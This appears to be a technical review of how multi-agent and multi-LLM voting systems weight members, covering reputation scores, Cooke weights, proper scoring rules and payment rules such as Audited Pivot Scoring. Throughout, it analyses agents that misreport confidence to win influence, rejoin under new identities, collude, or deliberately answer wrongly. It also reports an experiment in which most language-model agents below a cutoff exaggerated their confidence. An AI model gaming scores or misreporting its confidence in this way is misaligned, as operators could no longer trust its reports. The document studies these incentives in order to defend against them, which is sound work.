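Scoring agents by how often they agree with the group's answer can reward the wrong agents. Suppose three copies of one model always give the same answer to yes-or-no questions and are right 70% of the time, while two independent agents are each right 90% of the time. The copies form a majority on every question, so they always agree with the result and their scores approach 1.0. Each independent agent agrees with them only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), so its score approaches 0.66. The group then gives more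 weight to its less accurate members. If the scores reflected true accuracy, log-odds weights would let the two independent agents overrule the copies whenever they agreed with each other.

Overclaiming makes the problem worse when stated confidence also affects the vote. An agent that wins by claiming certainty has voted with the final decision, so its false claim improves its record and makes later votes easier to win.

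*Deliberative Curation* acknowledges that its argument for reputation is circular, since it assumes that honest agents already hold most of the voting weight. It adds one outside correction, a large penalty for agents that approved an item the group later retracts. In its simulations, removing reputation weights lowered the share of accepted items that were good by 3.2 percentage points under moderate conditions and by 6.9 when only a quarter of the agents were honest. Hiding votes until everyone had voted had a larger effect, of 8.2 and 8.6 points. The agents were simple programs rather than language models, and the honest ones voted according to each item's true quality, so the simulations left out the shared mistakes that make agreement misleading.

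Filtering out agents that disagree with the majority has the same weakness. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* describes a version of the Beta system that discards buyers whose ratings conflict with most other ratings. When most ratings come from dishonest buyers, it discards the honest ones.

### Starting again under a new name

An agent with a bad record can escape it by rejoining under a new identity. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019) calls this whitewashing. An agent with 10 right answers out of 50 has a Beta score of 0.21, while a newcomer starts at 0.5. Log-odds weighting limits the benefit because it gives a newcomer zero weight. But if the weight is trust times stated confidence, a newcomer that claims 1.0 gets a weight of 0.50, while a proven agent with a trust score of 0.8 that honestly reports 0.6 gets 0.48.

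Sporas, an older reputation system, starts newcomers at the lowest possible score so that changing identity never helps, but the group then ignores a capable new agent until it has built a record. *Deliberative Curation* gives newcomers a small fixed weight, which an operator can exploit by creating thousands of agents at almost no cost. If the minimum weight were 0.05, forty new identities would have as much influence as two fully trusted agents. The protocol therefore also needs registration costs or limits on new accounts.

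DynaTrust starts every agent with a trust score of 1.0. When an agent's score falls too low, the system cuts it off and starts a replacement with the same role, an empty memory and a reset trust score. This works if the agent's memory caused the problem. If the harmful behavior comes from the model's training and the replacement runs on the same model, the replacement has the same flaw, but its trust score no longer reflects it.

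## Do weights based on proper scoring rules make honest reporting pay?

Weights based on proper scoring rules can make honest reporting the best strategy for an agent that wants influence over later questions. This works if the agent's weight changes in direct proportion to its score. If the aggregator passes the score through another formula first, exaggerating confidence can again gain the agent more influence than reporting it honestly. Such weights give little protection against an agent that wants to win the current vote, because the agent loses weight only after that vote.

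### Cooke-style weights

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) adapts a method that Roger Cooke developed for combining the judgments of human experts. Each model gives a probability for every option on a set of "seed" questions, which are multiple-choice and have known answers. Its score is the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the right options. Separately for each subject, the aggregator raises e to the power of each model's score and divides the results by their sum, so that the weights add up to 1.

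Raising e to the score undoes the logarithm, so before the division each weight is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right answers. Suppose two models each get nine of ten yes-or-no seed questions right, so that weights based on accuracy alone would be equal. With the score-based weights, a model that reports 0.9 every time has a weight of 0.72, while a model that reports 0.999 every time has a weight of 0.50.

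On a real question, the aggregator multiplies each model's probabilities by its weight and adds them up. The option with the highest total wins.

Zheng and Zhang tested this on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, using a fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds. One group was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, and the other was those three plus four open or less capable models.

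| Group | Test | Best single model | Majority vote | Cooke weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models | MMLU | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| Three strong models | MMLU-Pro | 87.8% | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Seven mixed models | MMLU | 93.5% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Seven mixed models | MMLU-Pro | 88.0% | 84.2% | 87.8% |

When all the models were strong, the weights hardly mattered. Adding the four weaker models lowered the majority-vote score on MMLU-Pro by 2.8 points, but the Cooke-weighted score by only 0.3. But all seven models together did no better on that test than Claude alone, so the main benefit of the weights there was to limit how much the weaker models lowered the score.

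### Five experts who are wrong about economics

In a harder test, Zheng and Zhang added five synthetic experts to the three strong models. These experts were generally reliable but confidently wrong on economics.

| Method | Economics | All subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of probabilities | 67.4% | 92.2% |
| Majority vote | 71.6% | 93.3% |
| Log-score weights, same for all subjects | 84.7% | 94.6% |
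| Accuracy weights, separate for each subject | 85.8% | 96.6% |
| Cooke weights, separate for each subject | 88.9% | 97.4% |

On economics, Cooke weights beat the majority vote by 17.3 points, but accuracy weights, which ignore confidence, beat it by 14.2. The proper score may not explain the remaining 3.1 points either. The accuracy weights appear to use an exponential formula that gives a model that is always wrong 37% of the weight of one that is always right, whereas a Cooke weight can fall almost to zero. Accuracy weights that fell as sharply for inaccurate models might do as well as Cooke weights.

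The majority vote's score of 71.6% is surprisingly high for a group in which five of eight voters were wrong about the subject. The synthetic experts probably split their votes among different wrong answers, since MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. If they had agreed on the same wrong answer each time, they would have won nearly every vote.

The more serious limitation is that these experts also failed the economics seed questions. A strategic agent could instead answer the seed questions honestly, earn a high weight and inflate its confidence later, since the aggregator never scores the real questions. Suppose three agents have equal weights. Two report a 0.3 probability of "yes", and the third believes the probability is 0.6. If the third agent reports 0.6, the group's average is 0.4 and "no" wins. If it reports 1.0, the average is 0.53 and "yes" wins, without any penalty for the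 agent.

Hiding the seed questions among the real ones would discourage agents from constantly inflating their confidence, but not from inflating it on the few questions that matter to them. Track records have the same limitation.

Seed questions also have to resemble the real ones, as Zheng and Zhang acknowledge, and the method needs enough of them. In the seven-model group, accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 85.9% with five seed questions per subject to 87.4% with fifty.

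### How a proper score can reward exaggeration

If the aggregator receives the right answer to every question, it can score every report without seeds. But it still has to turn the scores into weights, which can undo the incentive to be honest.

For example, an aggregator might multiply each expert's weight by exp(−2 × squared error) after every question. The squared error is a proper score. Suppose an expert believes that an event has a probability of 0.6 and reports r. The expected multiplier is

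0.6 × exp(−2(1−r)²) + 0.4 × exp(−2r²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1.5(1−r)/r = exp(2−4r), which holds at r ≈ 0.87. The table compares this update with a linear one, which multiplies the weight by 1 − 0.5 × squared error.

| Report | Exponential, event happens | Exponential, event doesn't happen | Exponential, expected | Linear, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (honest) | 0.726 | 0.487 | 0.630 | 0.880 |
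| 0.87 | 0.967 | 0.220 | 0.668 | 0.844 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.135 | 0.654 | 0.800 |

Under the exponential update, reporting 0.87 gives the expert about 6% more expected weight than reporting honestly, because equal increases in error remove less and less weight. The expert's large error when the event doesn't happen therefore removes too little weight to cancel the gain when it does.

The linear update restores honesty. If the expert's belief is q and the update rate is η, the expected multiplier is

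1 − η[q(1−q) + (r−q)²]

which is highest when r = q. Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, state the general condition: experts stay honest if their chance of selection depends linearly on a bounded proper loss.

Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, point out that the standard exponential update, called Hedge, does not make honest reporting the best strategy even in the simplest model of what experts want. The incentive to misreport shrinks when the update changes weights less. With a factor of 0.1 instead of 2, the same expert would do best to report 0.605.

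Cooke weights have a mild form of this problem because they also use an exponential. With N seed questions, an agent maximizes its expected weight, before division by the total, by raising its honest odds to the power N/(N−1). An agent that believes 0.6 would report 0.62 with five seeds and 0.602 with fifty. With a single seed, its weight would be the probability it gave to the right answer, so its best report would be 1.0.

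### Experts who want weight

Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, worked out the theory for forecasters who care about their standing, such as pollsters whose ratings affect their business. In each round of their model:

1. Each expert forms a belief about a yes-or-no event and reports a probability, which may differ from the belief.
2. The aggregator combines the reports, using the experts' current weights, and makes its own prediction.
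3. The outcome becomes known, and the aggregator multiplies each expert's weight by a factor that depends on that expert's report and the outcome.

Each expert reports whatever maximizes its expected weight after the round, so honest reporting is optimal exactly when the factor in step 3 is a proper scoring rule. This is true even if experts collude to maximize their combined weight, because the combined weight is highest when each expert maximizes its own.

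The standard linear update already gives experts an incentive to report honestly when it uses squared error, but not when it uses absolute error (the gap between report and outcome). Under absolute error, an expert that believes the probability of "yes" is 0.49 does best to report 0. If a second expert with equal weight believes and reports 1.0, the two reports average 0.5 and the aggregator has to guess, even though the experts' average belief of 0.745 favors "yes".

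Roughgarden and Schrijvers focused on aggregators judged by absolute error, partly because the polling site FiveThirtyEight used that measure to rate pollsters. The table shows how large the aggregator's total error can become in the long run, as a multiple of the best expert's. The best expert's error is calculated from its beliefs, not its reports.

| Aggregator's prediction | Experts | Weight update | Worst-case multiple |
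|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | Honest | Absolute error | At most 2 |
| "Yes" or "no" | Selfish | Absolute error | At least 4 |
| "Yes" or "no" | Selfish | Spherical score | At most 2 + √2, or 3.41 |
| A probability | Honest | Absolute error | At most 1 |
| A probability | Selfish | Brier score | At most 2.62 |

The spherical score is another proper scoring rule. It divides the probability that the expert gave to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1−r)²).

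The multiple of 4 comes from an example. One expert always reports 0, another always reports 1, and over 100 rounds the outcome is always the opposite of what the aggregator predicts, so the aggregator makes 100 errors. Exactly one expert's report is wrong in each round, so the better expert's reports are wrong at most 50 times. If each expert was certain whenever its report was right, but had a belief close to 0.5 whenever its report was wrong, the better expert's beliefs have a total error of only about 25, a quarter of the aggregator's. The aggregator could have learned from the experts' doubts if they had reported them.

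No proper scoring rule can reduce the worst case to the multiples for honest experts. Under mild technical conditions, neither can updates that leave experts with a reason to lie. This is because the score that keeps experts honest differs from the error the aggregator is meant to reduce. Suppose one expert reports 0.5 in two rounds, while another is certain in both and right once. Each has a total absolute error of 1, but their total squared errors are 0.5 and 1, so a squared-error update gives the hedging expert more weight. Roughgarden and Schrijvers construct a sequence of events in which the aggregator gives the hedging expert too much weight and then makes further errors because of that expert's reports.

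These are worst cases, and results on ordinary data may be much better. In a simulation with ten experts who drifted between being well and badly informed, the loss with proper-score updates was about 1.02 times the best expert's loss after 10,000 rounds. With the absolute-error update, which experts responded to by exaggerating, the ratio settled between 1.15 and 1.2.

### Weights as wagers

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) object in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that experts should care about their share of the total weight, because nobody gains influence if every expert's weight doubles.

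If experts care about their share of the total weight, the linear update no longer makes honest reporting the best strategy, even with squared error. Suppose three experts start with equal weights, the update rate is 0.5, and two of them report 0. The third believes the probability is 0.5. If the event happens, the other two lose half their weight, so any weight the third keeps is a larger share of the total. Its best report is therefore slightly higher than its belief, at about 0.53. The gain over reporting 0.5 is tiny in this example.

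Freeman and colleagues solve this with a wagering mechanism, a scheme in which forecasters stake money on their predictions and divide the pot according to how well each one did. The payouts always add up to the stakes. In their Weighted-Score Update, the stakes are shares of influence. If π is an expert's share, its new share is

π × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss))

where the average weights each expert's loss by its share. An expert gains influence if it does better than the average and loses influence if it does worse.

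In the three-expert example, each share starts at 1/3. If the event happens, the third expert's loss is 0.25 and the others' losses are 1 each, so the third expert's share rises to 0.417 and the others fall to 0.292 each. If the event doesn't happen, the third expert's share falls to 0.306 and the others rise to 0.347 each. The new shares add up to 1 without rescaling, so each expert's share stays linear in its own loss, and an expert does best by reporting its belief.

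Each expert stakes a fraction of its share, set by the rate η, which can be at most 0.5. If experts staked their whole share, one bad forecast could remove most of an expert's influence, and the expert might take a long time to regain it.

The update also keeps the aggregator's regret low. Regret is the aggregator's total loss minus the total loss of the single expert that turns out to have been best. With K experts and T rounds, the expected regret is at most

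2√(T ln K)

For ten experts and 10,000 questions, the limit on total regret is about 303, or 0.03 per question. The average regret falls toward zero as the number of questions grows, which researchers call "no regret". For 100 questions, the limit is 0.30 per question, which is too weak to be useful because an aggregator that always reported 0.5 would have a squared error of only 0.25. A group that answers a few dozen questions therefore has an incentive to report honestly but no useful guarantee of accuracy.

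In a test on forecasts of 267 American football games, the Weighted-Score Update performed almost identically to the ordinary linear update, and the standard exponential update did better than both. But all three received the same forecasts from human contestants, so the test doesn't capture any exaggeration that the linear and exponential updates might have encouraged.

### Why this result does not contradict the earlier one

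Roughgarden and Schrijvers found that selfish experts make vanishing regret impossible, while Freeman and colleagues achieved it. They measured the aggregator's success differently. Freeman and colleagues require a proper loss, such as squared error, and use it both to update the experts' shares and to judge the aggregator. Experts therefore gain influence when their forecasts have been good by the same measure that is used to judge the aggregator. An aggregator judged by absolute error, which is not proper, has to reward experts by a different measure.

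Freeman and colleagues' positive result holds under the harder assumption that experts care about their share of the total weight, which is why they needed a new update. If experts cared only about their unadjusted weight, the ordinary linear update with squared error would already make honest reporting optimal and have no regret.

The no-regret guarantee only compares a voting group with its best single member. Groups vote in the hope of doing better than that member, as Shapley and Grofman's five voters did with log-odds weights. An aggregator could have no regret and still fail to do so.

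### Experts who plan several rounds ahead

The Weighted-Score Update assumes that each expert looks only one round ahead. An expert that cares about its influence much later can sometimes gain by misreporting, though the gains were very small in the examples Freeman and colleagues found.

In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) study experts who want to be selected in future rounds, whatever weight they give each round. They begin with contests that choose whoever has the best total score. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5, and Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is the best forecaster but can't win, because Bob scores higher if the event happens and Charlie scores higher if it doesn't. She would win half the time if she reported 0 or 1. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball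 results admitted to distorting forecasts in this way.

The exponential update makes such contests less winner-take-all, because an expert with a slightly better score gets only a slightly better chance of selection. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, for update rates η below 1/4, any report more than 4η from the expert's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the other experts do. At a rate of 0.01, a sensible expert therefore stays within 0.04 of its belief. The exponential update that rewarded a report of 0.87 had a rate of 2, far above the 1/4 limit.

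Small exaggerations do little harm to the aggregator. With n experts and T questions, its regret, measured against the best expert's beliefs, is at most 2√(10T ln n). For ten experts and 10,000 questions, this is about 960, roughly three times the limit for the Weighted-Score Update. At the matching update rate of about 0.005, reports would be within 0.02 of beliefs. An operator that can accept errors of this size can keep a standard algorithm and lower its update rate.

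*No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) extends the theory to aggregators that choose several experts at once, although it assumes that experts look only one round ahead. One of its methods adds random noise to each expert's total loss and picks the experts with the lowest noisy totals. Laplace noise keeps experts approximately honest, but Gaussian noise does not. The method resembles Top-K selection, except that it selects experts by their past scores, so an expert can't get selected by claiming more confidence on the current question.

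Getting exact honesty from experts who plan ahead is possible but harder. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) achieves it with a lottery. For every past question, the aggregator draws one expert at random and gives it a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4. An expert who is drawn therefore gets a point half the time if its forecast was perfect and three-quarters of the time if it was the worst possible. The expert with the fewest points makes the next prediction, and the aggregator repeats all the draws before each new question.

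An expert has reason to report honestly because its chance of a penalty is linear in its own loss. Drawing only one expert per question also matters. If every expert could receive a point for the same question, the shared outcome would link their points, and Komiyama and colleagues show that honest reporting could then stop being the best strategy.

But drawing one expert wastes most of the available information. With N experts, regret grows as √(TN), up to a logarithmic factor, compared with √(T ln N) when the experts would be honest without an incentive. For a hundred experts, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor, √T is multiplied by 10 instead of 2.1. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that every method that keeps experts exactly honest has regret about this large, but have not proved it.

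Their guarantee also requires each expert to believe that the rounds are independent. Suppose an expert thinks it can beat a rival only if the rival does badly on the first question, and that the rival would then do badly on all the others. The expert should choose its first report as if that case were certain, even if this means misstating its belief. Language models could easily have such beliefs about one another, since a model that fails one question in a subject is likely to fail similar ones.

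### When the aggregator sees only the chosen expert's forecast

Asking every model every question is expensive, so an operator might ask only one model per question and see only how that model did. With this kind of feedback, MARGIN stopped learning about the models it seldom chose, so its calibration error rose sharply.

Freeman and colleagues adapted the Weighted-Score Update to this setting and called the result WSU-UX. It sometimes picks an expert at random, so every expert keeps some chance of being chosen. It divides each observed loss by the probability of having chosen that expert, which makes up for the rounds in which that expert's loss was not observed. The table shows how the regret of several methods grows with the number of rounds T and experts K.

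| Method | Experts it keeps honest | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| EXP3, a standard algorithm | None | √(TK ln K) |
| WSU-UX | Those who look one round ahead | T^(2/3) × (K ln K)^(1/3) |
| WSU-UX with a corrected loss | Those who look one round ahead | √(TK ln K) |
| The penalty lottery with random exploration | Those who plan ahead | T^(2/3) × K^(1/3) × log T |

Mortazavi and colleagues proved that WSU-UX has worst-case regret of order T^(2/3), whatever its settings, compared with the standard rate of √T. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. About a month later, Zimmert and Marinov showed that the extra regret came from a flaw in the algorithm and that honest reporting doesn't require it. They reduced each observed loss by a small amount that depends on the chance of choosing that expert. The update stays linear in the loss, so experts remain honest, and the regret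 falls to the standard rate.

When experts plan ahead, requiring exact honesty may increase regret. Komiyama and colleagues believe that no exactly honest method can improve on regret that grows as T^(2/3) in this setting. But if the aggregator also gets a forecast from one extra expert, chosen at random each round, regret again grows roughly with √T. Doubling the number of forecasts would be a small expense for an operator that would otherwise need many more questions to find its best model.

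### Forecasting an event and voting for an answer

The experts in these models all forecast the same event, such as whether it will rain. A voting agent usually reports the chance that its own answer is right, so two agents with different answers are forecasting different events. Scoring those reports creates a new way to cheat, which is to give a wrong answer on purpose. An agent that is 60% sure of its answer and reports 60% has an expected Brier loss of 0.24. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and reports a confidence of 0, its loss is 0.

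Asking each agent for a probability for every option prevents this, because all the agents then forecast which option is right. Zheng and Zhang ask for probabilities this way, and the penalty lottery also works with more than two options. On a yes-or-no question, the aggregator can simply treat 0.8 confidence in "no" as a probability of 0.2 for "yes".

The difference in what the experts want is harder to remove. In the theory, an expert doesn't care what the group predicts, but a voting agent may care a great deal. The theory's aggregator sets an expert's weight before the expert reports, so the report affects only the expert's later weight. Even with a fixed weight, though, a voting agent can change the result through the probability it states.

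Suppose ten agents have equal shares under the Weighted-Score Update, with the rate of 0.015 that suits 10,000 questions. The aggregator averages their probabilities and picks the more likely answer. One agent believes "yes" at 0.6 but claims 1.0, which raises the group's average by 0.04. If the average would otherwise have been 0.48, the lie changes the answer from "no" to "yes". The agent loses about 0.2% of its share in expectation. An agent that cares about this particular question would readily accept that loss, and on the last question the loss doesn't matter because the share won't be used again.

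Raising the rate to its maximum of 0.5 would increase the expected loss to about 7% of the agent's share, but honest agents' shares would then swing widely after every lucky or unlucky answer.

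## Can payments make honesty pay when confidence decides who is heard?

Payments can make honest reporting an agent's best policy even when confidence decides who is heard, if they cancel the agent's gain from being selected. In the six-agent selection experiment, 75.3% of the agents below the cutoff exaggerated their confidence enough to pass it under a plain Brier score when they could look up the payoffs. Only 2.1% and 0.8% did so under two payment rules that cancel the gain.

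These rules work only if the operator knows almost exactly how much selection is worth to each agent. They don't suit an agent whose only goal is to have its answer selected, because nobody can measure that value.

### Why a proper score is not enough

The Brier score penalizes small exaggerations very lightly, while selection is all or nothing. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, which ran the experiment, derives a simple condition from this. Suppose an agent would just miss a place if it reported its belief. Raising its report by d would win the place, which is worth b to the agent, and would add d² to its expected Brier loss. If the score has a weight of η, exaggerating pays whenever

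b > η × d²

With a weight of 1 and d = 0.2, an agent gains by exaggerating whenever the benefit exceeds 0.04. A heavier weight reduces the problem but never removes it, because any agent within √(b/η) of the cutoff still gains by exaggerating. If a place is worth 1, this includes every agent within 0.2 of the cutoff at a weight of 25, and every agent within 0.1 at a weight of 100.

A weighted vote has a similar cutoff, where an agent's weight tips the total toward its answer. An agent that doesn't know the other votes can't locate the cutoff, but it still gains from exaggerating, because a higher report makes its answer more likely to win. Suppose winning is worth 0.2, the score has a weight of 1, and each extra percentage point of confidence adds one percentage point to the chance of winning. Exaggerating by x then gains 0.2x and loses x², so the best exaggeration is 0.1. Lovén, Do and colleagues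 (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, give the general result for the Brier score, which is that exaggeration is proportional to the value of approval divided by twice the weight of the score.

If influence rises linearly like this, every agent exaggerates by the same amount, and the aggregator can subtract that amount unless reports have reached the top of the scale. But a linear rule selects agents poorly, because it gives weak ones a substantial chance of being chosen. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, prove that when perfect screening is possible, the operator's best approval rule is never linear, so the rule that selects agents best also distorts the reports it relies on.

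### Raising the cutoff instead

Lovén and Tarkoma's solution is to let agents exaggerate their confidence but have the operator raise the cutoff to compensate. Suppose an operator wants to use only agents that are at least 60% sure, selection is worth 0.04 to each agent, and the Brier score has a weight of 1. The operator then sets the cutoff at 0.6 + √0.04 = 0.8.

An agent whose actual confidence is 0.65 loses 0.0225 by claiming 0.8 but gains 0.04 from being heard, so it makes the claim. An agent whose actual confidence is 0.55 would lose 0.0625 for the same gain, so it reports honestly and is not heard. The operator therefore hears exactly the agents it wanted, without reimbursing any of them.

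However, every agent with a belief between 0.6 and 0.8 now reports 0.8, so the reports are no use as voting weights. The method also fails if selection is worth too much. In this example, even the highest possible cutoff, 1.0, deters weak agents only if the benefit is at most 0.4² = 0.16. In the six-agent experiment, a place was worth 1 and the score had a weight of 1, so no cutoff could have enforced a useful standard. With Top-K selection, the operator doesn't choose the cutoff, because it depends on what the other agents report.

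### Compensated proper scoring

A more direct remedy is to subtract the benefit of selection from the agent's payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain is too high. The forecaster is related to the indoor venue's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor books it. A proper score alone may not stop the forecaster from exaggerating the chance of rain. If the mayor pays the score minus the value of any kickback, the forecaster gains nothing by changing the decision.

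For agents competing for a place, the payment is

η × score − benefit of selection

The agent also receives the benefit, so its total payoff is η × score, which is highest when it reports its belief. Boutilier proves that every payment that keeps such an expert honest is a proper score minus the expert's own benefit.

The expert doesn't need to know how the decision depends on its report, because the operator can announce the score and promise to deduct whatever the chosen decision is worth to the expert. To do this, the operator must know how much each expert values each possible decision.

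Compensation can also give an expert a reason not to take part. If it expects to get its preferred decision without making a forecast, it can keep the whole benefit by staying out. To prevent this, its payoff from an honest forecast must be at least as high as its payoff from its favorite decision. That can be expensive, so Boutilier suggests using experts who have a small stake in the decision, share the operator's interests, or are required to take part. An operator that runs its own agents can require them to report.

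### Audited Pivot Scoring

The mechanism that *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* proposes, Audited Pivot Scoring, starts with compensated scoring and adds two terms. An agent's payment has four parts:

- **Compensation:** the operator subtracts the benefit of selection.
- **Credit for results:** if the agent wins a place and an audit finds its contribution relevant, it receives the value of the place.
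- **A charge for displacing others:** the agent pays the difference between the total reported confidence the others could have contributed without it and the total they contribute with it. Economists call this a pivot charge.
- **A proper score:** an audited agent receives 1 minus the squared error of its report, so higher is better here.

When there is only one place and it is worth 1, the charge equals the best rival's reported confidence. Suppose the rival reports 0.7 and the agent's actual confidence is 0.6. If the agent reports 0.8, it wins the place, expects 0.6 in credit, pays 0.7 and loses 0.04 in score. The table shows its expected payoff under each rule when the benefit of selection and the weight of the score are both 1.

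| Payment rule | Reports 0.6, no place | Reports 0.8, wins the place | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | 0.76 | 1 + 0.72 = 1.72 | +0.96 |
| Compensated proper scoring | 0.76 | 0.72 | −0.04 |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.76 | 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.72 = 0.62 | −0.14 |

The charge works like the price in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the highest losing bid. An agent that puts its chance of being right at 0.9 would expect 0.9 in credit and pay 0.7, so it would gain by taking the place. Claiming 1.0 would lower its score without changing the charge.

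Without the proper score, the credit and the charge would still produce the right selection, but the reports would be a poor guide to what the agents believe. In one case in the paper, an agent with a belief of 0.165 could have reported anything from 0.01 to 0.36 without affecting its payoff. With the score, its payoff depends on which value it reports.

Both remedies make honesty the best policy, so the extra terms matter only when something goes wrong. With a score weight of 1, an agent that is a distance g below the cutoff and inflates its confidence to pass loses about g² under compensated scoring and g + g² under Audited Pivot Scoring. For an agent 0.02 below the cutoff, the losses are 0.0004 and 0.0204. Compensated scoring therefore gives almost no protection against a small miscalculation near the cutoff.

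### What models did with a table of payoffs

The researchers tested both remedies on the six agents that had competed for two places in the earlier experiment. For each of 200 search queries, an agent could call a tool that listed the expected payoff of every report it was allowed to make. The tool did not mark the best report, and the agent chose which one to submit.

| | Brier score alone | Compensated scoring | Audited Pivot Scoring |
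|---|---|---|---|
| Agents below the cutoff that crossed it | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Average distance from initial report | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Reports with the highest payoff | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |
| Queries with the same selection as honest reports | 0.0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |

Both remedies almost eliminated exaggeration. The simpler one was 7 percentage points better at reproducing the honest selection, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The difference in crossings is less certain.

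Audited Pivot Scoring had fewer crossings but more wrong selections. A selection can also change when an agent with a place lowers its report, or when the two selected agents swap ranks. Crossings were so few that these other changes must account for most of the errors. The agents also chose the highest-paying report less often under Audited Pivot Scoring, perhaps because its payoffs were harder to compare.

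The experiment mostly tests whether a model will pick the best entry from a table. The tool calculated the payoffs from the agent's own initial confidence, so the honest report was the best entry under both remedies. The researchers did not test either remedy on agents without the tool. Without it, some agents had apparently failed to see that exaggerating would raise their payoff, and agents could just as easily fail to see that honesty would do so under the remedies.

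### What an optimizer did

In separate tests, a program replaced the models and chose the report with the highest expected payoff. These tests check the arithmetic of the payment rules but don't show how a language model would behave.

On the search queries, Audited Pivot Scoring made the same selection as honest reports would have 99.2% of the time, while the plain Brier score never did. Search quality (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.328 to 0.452, almost the same as with honest reports (0.453). In a second task, six specialist agents diagnosed 50 database failures, and the system forwarded two diagnoses for each. The success rate for the two diagnoses rose from 62.7% to 90.7%.

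Honest reports are only as useful as the beliefs behind them. When the agents first discussed their confidence, the Brier loss of their beliefs improved from 0.414 to 0.198, but the quality of the resulting search selection fell from 0.453 to 0.364. Audited Pivot Scoring then reproduced this worse selection exactly.

The next table shows how often each remedy led to the same selection as honest reports, in cases where the program made mistakes or the operator misjudged the benefit of selection.

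| Replay | Compensated scoring | Audited Pivot Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Exact payoffs | 100% | 100% |
| Random errors of about 0.05 in each payoff | 41.0% | 59.7% |
| Benefit of selection misjudged by 5% | About 15% | 46.5% |

Audited Pivot Scoring was more robust, as expected from the extra cost of crossing the cutoff. Under random errors, compensated scoring matched it only when its score had about eight times the weight, which would make the payments much larger and more volatile. But the random errors in the replay may not resemble models' mistakes, and in the one comparison with real models, compensated scoring produced the honest selection more often.

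### How well must the operator know the benefit?

A 5% error has such a large effect because of the same condition that makes the plain Brier score fail. If a place is worth 1.05 and the operator subtracts 1, the agent still gains 0.05 from being selected. Under compensated scoring with a weight of 1, any agent within √0.05 ≈ 0.22 of the cutoff then benefits from exaggerating. Under Audited Pivot Scoring with one place, only agents within about 0.05 of the cutoff benefit. If the operator instead subtracts 0.05 too much, being selected leaves the agent 0.05 worse off, and an agent just above the cutoff does better by underreporting and giving up its place.

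Boutilier shows that if the operator knows the benefit approximately, both the size of an exaggeration and the resulting harm are limited. With a fixed cutoff, agents exaggerate to cross it only if they are already close, where the operator is nearly indifferent between the two decisions. But an agent 0.22 below the cutoff isn't very close, so the operator needs either a good estimate of the benefit or a heavily weighted score.

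The guarantee for Audited Pivot Scoring covers only benefits that the platform controls, such as exposure or credits. An operator that controls a benefit may be able to remove it instead of using payment rules. In the six-agent experiment, no agent crossed the cutoff when selection earned nothing. The payment rules are more useful where selection has inherent value that the operator can price but not remove, as when a search platform sends traffic to the sources it selects.

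Neither remedy can cancel a benefit that an agent gets from outside the platform. An agent that promotes its owner's product, or tries to make a false answer win, would not report to the operator how much a win is worth.

### Auditing one case in ten

Both remedies require checking whether contributions were right, including those of agents that didn't win a place. To save money, the operator can audit a random sample of cases and scale up the payments so that the expected payoff stays the same. If it audits one case in ten, for example, it multiplies each audited score and credit by 10.

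The actual payments become erratic when few cases are audited. If every case is audited, the agent that believes it is right with probability 0.9 and wins the place from a rival at 0.7 has an expected payoff of 1.11, with 0.2 from the place and 0.91 from the score. If one case in ten is audited, the agent loses 0.7 in each unaudited case and gains 19.2 in an audited case if it was right.

In the replays, auditing one case in ten multiplied the variance of payments by 15.4 for search queries and by 30.1 for database failures. More than half of the rounds had no audit. This test kept the reports fixed, so it doesn't show whether agents would respond differently to rare, large payments.

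The theory assumes that agents care only about their average payoff. An agent that dislikes risk would move its report toward 0.5, where the score depends less on the outcome. For example, if its satisfaction grows with the square root of its score, an agent that believes 0.8 does best to report about 0.74. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) looks for payments that keep such agents honest, but it assumes that the operator knows the agents' attitude to risk.

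### Collusion and deliberately bad answers

Agents with the same owner can cheat Audited Pivot Scoring if one underreports its confidence to reduce what the other pays for a place. Suppose one agent's true confidence is 0.9, its partner's is 0.7, and the next rival reports 0.3. If the partner reports 0.4 instead of 0.7, the winner pays 0.3 less and the partner loses only 0.09 in score, so the pair gains 0.21. Compensated scoring does not have this weakness, because an agent's payoff depends only on its own report and result.

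Both rules also assume that agents have already fixed their answers. If they haven't, an agent can still earn a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Under compensated scoring, this beats an honest attempt for any agent that isn't certain, since even a 0.9 chance of being right gives an expected score of only 0.91. Under Audited Pivot Scoring, agents likely to win the place do better with an honest attempt. The agent with a 0.9 chance of being right and a rival at 0.7 expects 1.11 from an honest attempt and 1 from a deliberate failure. But an agent that expects to lose the place still does better by failing on purpose.

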